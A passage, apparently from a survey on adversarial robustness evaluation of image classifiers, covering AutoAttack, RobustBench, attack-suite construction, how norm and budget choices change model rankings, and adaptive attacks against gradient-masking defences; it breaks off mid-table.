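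On Zhang and Wang's network, the cross-entropy attack alone left 64.42% accuracy, which overstates robustness even more than the published figure. The two targeted attacks each left less than 39%. Even without them, the Square Attack would have shown that 64.42% was too high, since it left accuracy five points lower. The full suite left 36.64%, which is 0.65 points below its best single attack, so on about 65 of the 10,000 test images the strongest attack failed and another succeeded.

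As in the comparison of loss functions, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of the network by Pang and colleagues, while the other two gradient attacks fooled it on every image. The developers' own evaluation was much better than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have been, but it still reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% when the true figure was 0%.

### What an evaluator would miss with only one of the four

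Croce and Hein counted on how many of the 49 models each component alone gave a lower accuracy than the published one. They also measured the largest gap between each component's result and that of the best component on the same model.

| Component | Below the published figure | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
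| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The 70-point figure for the Square Attack applies to the 46 models in the main comparison. One of three further CIFAR-10 models, tested at less common perturbation budgets, kept 88.55% accuracy under the Square Attack but only 0.01% under the targeted DLR attack.

Targeted DLR is clearly the best choice for an evaluator who can run only one attack, but its worst failure is still large enough to reorder most leaderboards. That failure occurred on a network by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps as the input changes, so that gradients give little information about nearby points. DLR left the network with 32.34% robust accuracy and the Square Attack left it with 20.44%, while FAB did not break a single image. On a CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues, the Square Attack left 71.43% and DLR left 0.53%. Nobody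 could have predicted so bad a failure from the Square Attack's results on MNIST, where it lowered the published figure for all nine models.

Most of AutoAttack's effect on any given model came from the single attack that worked best against it. Running the full suite lowered robust accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points more than that attack alone, and by only 0.01 points more for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. The suite's main benefit is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which attack a given model will resist.

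For a few models, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy also limits how much AutoAttack could have overstated it. One MNIST network, trained so that a verifier can certify it, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, at most 0.64 points above the true value, while the published 96.38% was at least 2.4 points too high. A CIFAR-10 network of the same kind on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Both gaps are small, but networks trained to be easy to certify may also be easy to attack reliably, and most models have no useful proven bound.

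### Randomised models

AutoAttack needs changes for models that can give different outputs for the same input. Croce and Hein replaced each gradient in Auto-PGD with the average of 20 gradients computed at the same point, and used only the untargeted losses. The Square Attack kept a change if it lowered the average loss over 20 queries, and ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 because each iteration now took more computation. They dropped FAB because its adversarial examples lie too close to the decision boundary to reliably stay misclassified when the model's output varies randomly.

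They made nine evaluations of models from three papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure every time, by more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. These are four of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | Published | Cross-entropy | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang et al. | 51.48% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% |
| Yang et al., adversarially trained | 52.8% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
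| Yang et al., not adversarially trained | 40.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Grathwohl et al., JEM-10 | 47.6% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% |

Cross-entropy, the least reliable gradient attack on deterministic models, was the strongest component in all nine cases. Maximising it lowers the model's confidence in the correct class as far as possible, so the example is more likely to stay misclassified when the model draws new random numbers.

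Only three of the nine results for the averaged version, those on the models of Wang and Yang, test the averaging, so the evidence for it is limited. The other six are for the JEM models of Grathwohl and colleagues, in which randomness plays little part. Croce and Hein attacked the least random of these with the ordinary deterministic attacks and reused the same examples on the others.

### RobustBench and its rules

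RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare models from different papers, which is possible because the suite has no settings to tune. Attack developers had learned little from earlier comparisons, most of which tested new attacks on two well-known defences. Croce and colleagues noted that on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network the best and second-best attacks were by then only 0.03 points apart. When the gap is that small, an attack can rank first by fitting the quirks of one network.

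RobustBench excludes models on which AutoAttack is unreliable: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with any randomness in their predictions, and those that run an optimisation loop to classify an image.

Croce and colleagues justify the exclusions by arguing that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Developers must also have a public paper and share the model's weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

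The rules do not guarantee that AutoAttack's figure is close to a model's true robust accuracy, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest value found by any attack. Anyone who finds a lower value can submit it, and the leaderboard ranks models by this column. AutoAttack also issues a warning if the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of Xiao's network. AutoAttack had measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%, but running the Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%.

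In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ listed 98 robust models, and 16 of them had a best-known accuracy below AutoAttack's. For 12 of the 16 the difference was less than 0.4 points. The other four were:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with approximate gradients for one layer |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | The same |
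| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples made on a related network |
| Xiao et al. | 18.50% | 7.40% | More restarts of the Square Attack |

If RobustBench ranked entries by AutoAttack alone, the larger MeanSparse network would be first instead of second, and Stable Neural ODE would be fifth instead of sixteenth. MeanSparse would also lead on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 44.78% under AutoAttack and its best-known robust accuracy as 42.25%. The leaderboard marks the results for Stable Neural ODE and Xiao's network as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. Some overestimates of two or three points therefore carry no warning, even though they are larger than the gaps between most neighbouring entries.

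### The leading models in 2026

| Leaderboard | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson et al. (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Wang et al. (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wang et al. (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Xu et al. (2024) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These were the leaders in spring 2026, and the leaderboard has changed little in recent years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, lists the same models first on the two CIFAR leaderboards for ℓ∞. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted the same number of CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ in July, 98, none published after 2024.

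Robust accuracy rose substantially before that. Mądry's network, with 44.04%, is now 79th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, almost 30 points behind the leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from scale, as the leading network is far larger and its training data included an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is about one point below that of an ordinary network on the same leaderboard, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

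### Letting an algorithm choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's components by judgement. Other researchers have tried to automate the choice, hoping for stronger suites or cheaper ones.

Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), by Mao and colleagues, chains attacks together so that each starts from the image the previous one produced. A genetic algorithm searches for chains that break many images in few steps. It returns several chains with different trade-offs between strength and computation, and the evaluator has to pick one. CAA works best when the evaluator repeats this search for every model. On the CIFAR-10 models with results for both CAA and AutoAttack, the two are usually within 0.05 points of each other, and CAA's largest gain is about 0.15 points, on Carmon's network.

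Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, proposed a simpler method called AutoAE. It starts with an empty suite S and repeatedly adds the attack a, with a number of iterations t, that has the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(S+\langle a,t\rangle)-Q(S)}{t}$$

where Q is the share of images that a suite breaks. It stops when no attack breaks any new image or when the suite would exceed a limit on total iterations.

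For example, suppose that out of 100 images, attack A breaks 40 in 50 iterations, B breaks 45 in 100 iterations, and C breaks 20 in 100 iterations. AutoAE picks A first because it breaks the most images per iteration. If A has already broken 35 of the images that B breaks but only 5 of those that C breaks, B would add 10 new images and C would add 15. AutoAE therefore picks C next, although C breaks the fewest images on its own.

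Liu and colleagues proved that such a suite breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible suite from the same pool with the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that adding an attack to a suite never breaks more new images than adding it to part of that suite. The guarantee is weak in practice, because if the best suite would break half of the images, a suite could meet the guarantee by breaking only 32%. It also applies only to the model and images used to build the suite.

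Liu and colleagues built one suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. For each norm they used a single, fairly old model, ranked 49th on the leaderboard at the time for ℓ∞ and 14th for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ suite had four attacks and the ℓ2 suite had three, and building them took about half as much computing time as CAA's search. Without further tuning, the suites matched or beat both AutoAttack and CAA on 44 of 45 leading RobustBench models, and on 29 they gave the lowest accuracy then known.

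On the ten leading CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ comparison, AutoAE's estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of at most nine images out of 10,000. AutoAE's reduction in computation is more useful, since AutoAttack's gradient attacks alone can take 1,900 iterations per image.

Part of that saving comes from leaving out the Square Attack. AutoAE's pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so no suite built from it can include a gradient-free one. The omission did little harm in these tests because RobustBench had already excluded models with zero gradients, but on a network like Xiao's the suite could miss errors that AutoAttack finds.

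Published improvements also don't always reach the leaderboard. CAA's 59.38% for Carmon's network predates the 2022 comparison, but in April 2026 RobustBench still listed 59.53% as the best-known value. The best-known column does include an Adaptive AutoAttack evaluation of MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks, run by its own developers. It lowered the model's accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100. Other researchers used attacks chosen for particular models to lower the results for MeanSparse, Stable Neural ODE and Xiao's network by 2 to 11 points, far more than any of these attacks did.

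## How the choice of norm and budget changes the ranking of models

A leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy at one budget in one norm, and a small change to either can reverse the order. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues found that the network Mądry and colleagues had trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 kept 88% accuracy at that budget, while Binary ABS, the version of ABS with rounded pixels, kept 77%. At a budget of 0.35, Binary ABS was far more accurate than Mądry's network.

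The median distance to an error for Mądry's network was 0.34, so its accuracy fell abruptly, from 88% at 0.30 to 50% at 0.34. Binary ABS did not fall to 50% until 0.44. Binary ABS is hard to attack, so its true accuracy may be lower than measured, but Mądry's network certainly classifies no more than half of the images correctly at 0.35.

### Why two curves cross

A robustness curve starts at the clean accuracy and drops a little at each image's distance to its nearest error. It is steep where many images have their nearest error at about the same distance. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed comparing models by the whole curve instead of by their accuracy at a single budget.

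*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example of two classifiers whose ranking reverses as the budget grows. The first classifier's boundary passes very close to half of the points and far from the rest. The second's lies between ε and 2ε from every point. At a budget of ε, the first classifier has 50% robust accuracy and the second has 100%. At 2ε, the first still has 50% and the second has 0%.

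They also proved that robustness curves can cross at any budget. For any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. The proof puts the two classes on a line with a wide gap between them. One classifier has its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so each classifier's curve depends only on the points on its own side, and those points can be placed freely.

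The robustness curves of real models also cross as the budget changes. Risse and colleagues ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers, including some trained with KW and MMR. KW trains a network so that a verifier can certify it, and MMR pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
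| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, though only one point behind the third-best. Papers had used budgets throughout this range, so a developer could have picked a budget that favoured almost any of the four.

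Training for one budget can cause models' accuracy curves to cross. If training moves the decision boundary only just past the chosen budget, accuracy is high at that budget but collapses at slightly larger ones. Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change near the training budget for one defence on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Mądry's network fits this pattern. Testing only at the training budget misses the collapse, yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues checked from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

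### Changing the norm

The norm can reverse a ranking even for linear classifiers. The two-input classifier with score 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 1 gives the point (0.6, 0.35) a score of 1.4. A second classifier, with score 5·x1 − 1.6, gives it the same score. Their distances to an error are:

| Norm | 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 1 | 5·x1 − 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| ℓ2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ℓ1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

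The second classifier uses only x1, so an attacker gains nothing by also changing x2. It is therefore more robust than the first in ℓ∞ but less robust in ℓ1.

Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for any single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. But the amount differs between classifiers, so Risse and colleagues could build two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues showed this with points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. The ℓ2 curve drops from 100% to zero at a budget of 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in steps.

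A model that is robust at ε in ℓ∞ is also robust at the same ε in ℓ2, because the ℓ∞ size of a change is never larger than its ℓ2 length. This is of little use at the customary budgets, because the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is only about 0.031 and the ℓ2 leaderboard uses 0.5.

### AttackBench and the area under the curve

A weak attack may overstate one model's robustness more than another's. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, different models score highest under FGSM and PGD on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Ranking models therefore requires attacks that find misclassified inputs close to the originals at every budget. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests which attacks do this.

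AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model, so this limit allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counts the queries itself, stops any attack that exceeds the limit, and keeps the closest adversarial example it found. For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which they succeed.

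It then takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances give the lowest curve available, and the optimality index measures how close a single attack comes to it:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{C\,\varepsilon_0-A}{C\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here C is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A_best is the area under the lowest curve over the same range. The index is 1 if the attack matches the best distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no error within ε₀.

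The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, counting images the model misclassifies before the attack as 0 and distances above ε₀ as ε₀. If the best distances for two images are 0.4 and 1.0, and an attack finds 0.5 and 1.2, then ε₀ is 1, A_best is 0.7 and A is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The attack's optimality is (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.7), or about 83%.

Cinà and colleagues averaged this index over five CIFAR-10 models, and separately over four ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10 the leaders were:

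| Norm | Best attack | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack | 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, level with Auto-PGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with targets | 97.6% |

The same attacks led on ImageNet, except that Auto-PGD narrowly beat PDPGD in ℓ1. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks would have improved every result.

The classic attacks scored lower, except for the basic iterative method, which scored 94.6% in ℓ∞. FGSM scored 63% in ℓ∞, and Foolbox's version of DeepFool scored 41% in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ version of Carlini–Wagner scored 62.5%, but the limit puts it at a disadvantage because it normally takes far more steps.

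Some of the largest differences came from the software:

- **Restarts.** Auto-PGD's optimality in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 was 91% with the original code and 26% with the version in ART, another attack library. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which uses up the queries before the search gets to smaller budgets.
- **Loss.** On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD scored 39% and the version in the library AdvLib 97%. The original ran with cross-entropy and AdvLib's version with DLR.
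- **Wasted passes.** Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do.
- **Crashes.** The original Brendel–Bethge code stops if any image lacks a misclassified starting point. One library's DeepFool and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN also crashed on some inputs.

Foolbox's ℓ2 Brendel–Bethge attack found an error on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the size of the change. A working attack should succeed on nearly all images without a limit, so the low score is not evidence against the method itself.

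### Building a suite for a fixed number of queries

AttackBench ranks attacks individually. Scionis and colleagues use the same index to build suites in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work in every norm. Four are σ-zero, FMN, DDN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget the way FMN does. The other three, PDPGD, PDGD and ALMA, resemble Carlini–Wagner but adjust the constant c as they run. Each attack can also target any of nine wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points.

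A greedy algorithm divides the queries among these runs:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider every way of raising one run's allowance, in steps of 100 and up to 1,000.
3. Make the change that adds the most optimality per extra query, averaged over a set of models.
4. Repeat until the total is spent or no change helps.

AutoAE uses a similar rule but counts the images broken at one budget, whereas this algorithm is meant to lower the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues saved the resulting suites at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, separately for each norm. Each larger suite extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop early or continue the same run.

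The best single attack is not always worth including in a suite. DDN led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking but gets no queries in any ℓ2 suite, presumably because the other attacks find nearly all the adversarial examples it finds. In ℓ0, by contrast, σ-zero gets 8,500 of the 12,000 queries.

The evaluation covered 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The algorithm used 17 of the models to build the suites, and the other 13 served as a held-out test. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the suites were not overfitted to the first group.

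### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues first compared robust accuracy at AutoAttack's own budgets. For CIFAR-10 these are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. The results for the 13 held-out models and the 12,000-query suites were:

| Norm | Suite at least as strong | Mean accuracy compared with AutoAttack | AutoAttack's queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 models | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
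| ℓ1 | 10 models | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 models | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

In ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, AutoAttack is still slightly ahead, and four of the suite's five successes are ties.

The suite clearly beats AutoAttack in ℓ2, but twelve of the held-out models had been trained for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ0, so the ℓ2 test measures them in a norm they were not trained for. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 alone, the two attacks' results differ by at most 0.1 points, even though the algorithm had used those four models to build the suite. The suite's largest gains were on ImageNet, where one model's ℓ2 accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the suite.

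The suites did better over the whole curve, with optimality at least equal to AutoAttack's on 13 models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison favours the suites because the greedy algorithm maximises optimality and the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. This could matter in ℓ∞, where the averages are close, at 99.6% for the suite and 99.2% for AutoAttack.

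Which method needs fewer queries depends on the model. AutoAttack skips images that it has already broken, so it needs only about 200 queries per image on a model with no robustness and about 7,000 on one with 71% robust accuracy. In ℓ2, the 4,000-query suite was already at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and it uses fewer queries on robust models but more on weak ones. In ℓ∞, the 12,000-query suite uses more queries than AutoAttack and usually gives a slightly worse estimate of accuracy at 8/255 alone. For a whole accuracy curve, AutoAttack needs a new run at every perturbation budget.

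The nested suites can also save queries when a developer wants to know whether a new model beats an old one. More queries can only lower a curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new model without running more queries. Scionis and colleagues show this with a real pair of CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞. The verdict could still change if a different attack lowered the old model's curve.

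### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by their AutoAttack results at each of the ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the range. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of this movement is expected, because the ranking at budgets near zero is the order of clean accuracy, and small differences can reorder models that are within a few points of each other.

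Changing the norm has a larger effect. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under the 12,000-query suites, with the labels that Scionis and colleagues use.

| Model | Trained for | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 (Gowal et al.) | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| C8 (Jiang et al.) | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| C9 (Maini et al.) | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
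| C11 (Rade et al.) | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| C16 (Zhong et al.) | ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C6 ranks first of the five models in ℓ∞ but fourth in ℓ1. C8 and C6 are nearly equal in ℓ2, but C8 is 44 points ahead of C6 in ℓ1 and 31 points behind in ℓ∞. C11, trained only for ℓ2, beats C9 in all three norms, although C9 was trained for all three. Union accuracy is at most 43.6% for C11 and at most 7.8% for C6.

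### A ranking without a chosen budget

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to avoid choosing a budget within a norm. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved against the suite. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve.

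Suppose model A has distances of 0.1 and 0.9 on two images, and model B has 0.5 on both. The imaginary model has the larger distance on each image, 0.5 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.7, so A and B both have an index of 0.5/0.7, or 71%. But B is more robust at a budget of 0.3, and A is more robust at 0.7. A user with a particular budget needs to know about these differences, which the index averages out.

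The index also depends on which other models are in the pool. If a third model had distances of 0.5 and 2.0, the indices of A and B would drop to 40% even though neither model had changed. Their order would stay the same, because every model's area is divided by the same number. Within one norm, the index therefore ranks models by their mean distance, and a few images with very large distances can raise a model's rank.

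The choice of attacks affects the ranking more than the query budget does. In ℓ0, C15, another model by Zhong and colleagues, ranked third with 4,000 queries and fourth with 12,000. Six of the eight rankings, one for each norm and dataset, were identical at all three query levels, but all three levels use the same pool of attacks. Neither that pool nor AttackBench includes gradient-free attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair test of models with misleading gradients or with parts that have no gradient. Such a model could get an undeservedly high index.

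The index and the accuracy at a fixed budget can rank models very differently. C19, a network by Wang and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ robustness, has 70.3% accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while C9 has 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 has the slightly higher ℓ2 index, 60.4% against 59.5%. C8 ranks 14th of 20 by accuracy at 0.5 and third by the index. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the attacker can make changes larger than 0.5.

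### The case for one fixed budget

Croce and colleagues use established budgets at which an image should keep its true label, and test each model in the norm it was trained for. They criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for faults that include excessively large changes and mismatched threat models. An index based on the whole area shares some of these faults. For a model like C6, which still classifies two thirds of the images correctly at 8/255, much of the area comes from changes larger than the threat model allows.

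The distance between images of different classes gives a rough upper limit for sensible budgets. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest such ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. An image halfway between the two closest images is within half that distance of both, so no classifier can be robust on both at that budget or above. The limits are therefore about 0.44, 34/255 and 9/255. A curve can reasonably extend well past 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but not on the traffic signs.

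Setting the budget in advance also stops developers from waiting until after the test to choose the one that suits their model. It takes less computation too, since an attack can stop at the first error within ε instead of looking for the closest one. In the most studied setting, ranking the 20 CIFAR-10 models by accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ gives almost the same order as ranking them by the ℓ∞ index, and no model with any robustness at that budget moves by more than two places. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models, on ImageNet, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the leaderboard's budget.

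That stability holds for these models in ℓ∞, but not in ℓ2 or for Mądry's MNIST network. A developer can report accuracy at a fixed budget as the main result and also publish the curve of accuracy at nearby budgets, which on MNIST would have shown the drop between 0.30 and 0.34. If the application determines how much an attacker can change an input, the model with higher accuracy at that budget should be preferred, even if the other model has a larger area under its curve.

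## When a fixed suite fails: gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Some models defeat the usual attacks without being robust. The most common cause is gradient masking, where small changes to the input still cause errors but the model's gradients don't help an attack find those changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly under the original papers' threat models.

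### Three ways to lose a useful gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the model is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.69 does not change the code, so the gradient is zero. Rounding can also make the gradient zero when logits are very large.

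Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices at test time. One of the defences resizes each image to a random size and adds padding that places it at a random position before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position may be of little use for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defences that run a long loop before classifying the image, such as PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to rebuild the image piece by piece. Each step of the loop multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold.

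Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for all three, because the defence's design causes the masking. Networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training, as networks trained on FGSM examples do.

### Repairing the gradient

The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real model to get its output. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the troublesome part with a smooth function that gives nearly the same result. A step g that cleans an image changes it only slightly, so the attacker can often pretend that g does nothing:

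$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

For example, the two-input classifier that rounds its inputs to multiples of 0.05 has a true gradient of zero at (0.6, 0.35). If the attacker ignores the rounding, the gradient of the score is (3, −4) again, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 moves the input to (0.35, 0.6). The real classifier gives that point a score of −0.35 and so misclassifies it.

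BPDA should use its approximation only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation to compute the model's output, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and became much weaker on thermometer encoding. With the approximation used only for the gradient, BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

Against randomized models, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging k independent gradients reduces their random error by a factor of √k, so 100 draws cut it to a tenth. The developers of the resizing defence had tested it with an attack that used a few fixed sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the accuracy to zero.

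The third remedy, reparameterisation, spares the attacker from passing the gradient through the loop. The attacker searches over a new variable z, and a function h(z) turns it into an image that the loop would leave unchanged. In practice the loop may still change these images slightly, as it did with Defense-GAN, the defence that the new attacks broke only partly. A second attack on Defense-GAN, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

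Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" combined its encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. BPDA lowered that to 30%, well below the 47% of a network with adversarial training alone. The network had trained on examples from the paper's own weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

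### Thirteen defences and their adaptive tests

BPDA and EOT are tools for adaptive attacks, which are designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks essential because existing attacks were tuned and tested only on existing defences, so a new defence may stop them by accident.

By 2020 most developers had accepted this advice. In that year Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented all of them. Three of the papers contained no adaptive test. In the others the test existed but missed something. These are some of the results:

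| Defence | Original accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | What the original test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | The output jumps, so gradients need averaging over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Some operations in the model made gradients unreliable |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped after ten small steps |
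| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged finished examples, not gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | The attack tried to fool every detector at once |

The last row shows a fault that better gradients cannot fix. This defence has one detector for each class, and an input only has to get past the detector for the class the model predicts. The developers' attack maximised a loss that rewarded fooling all the detectors together, so even the exact maximum of that loss could be a worse adversarial example than one found by targeting a single class and its detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result.

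Defences that reject suspicious inputs need particular care. One of the thirteen adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change more than they would for a clean image. Carlini–Wagner examples lie close to the boundary and change too much, while PGD examples can be so far across it that they change too little. The new attack searched for a small change to the input that would reproduce the logits of a clean image from another class. This lowered accuracy to 17%, and adding EOT lowered it to zero.

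The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. For one detector, the original attack used a loss with four parts, two of which were not differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues dropped that loss, made an ordinary high-confidence adversarial example, and ran a binary search along the line back to the original image, which reduced accuracy to below 1%.

### A defence that kept 62% under AutoAttack

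The same thing happened in 2024 with *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence that shows the model several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its developers used AutoAttack and claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with no adversarial training. They also showed that a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the change produced recognisable features of the target class, as it does with many robust models.

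In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with the developers' released code because the larger models behind the highest figures were not public. They then built an adaptive attack in stages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
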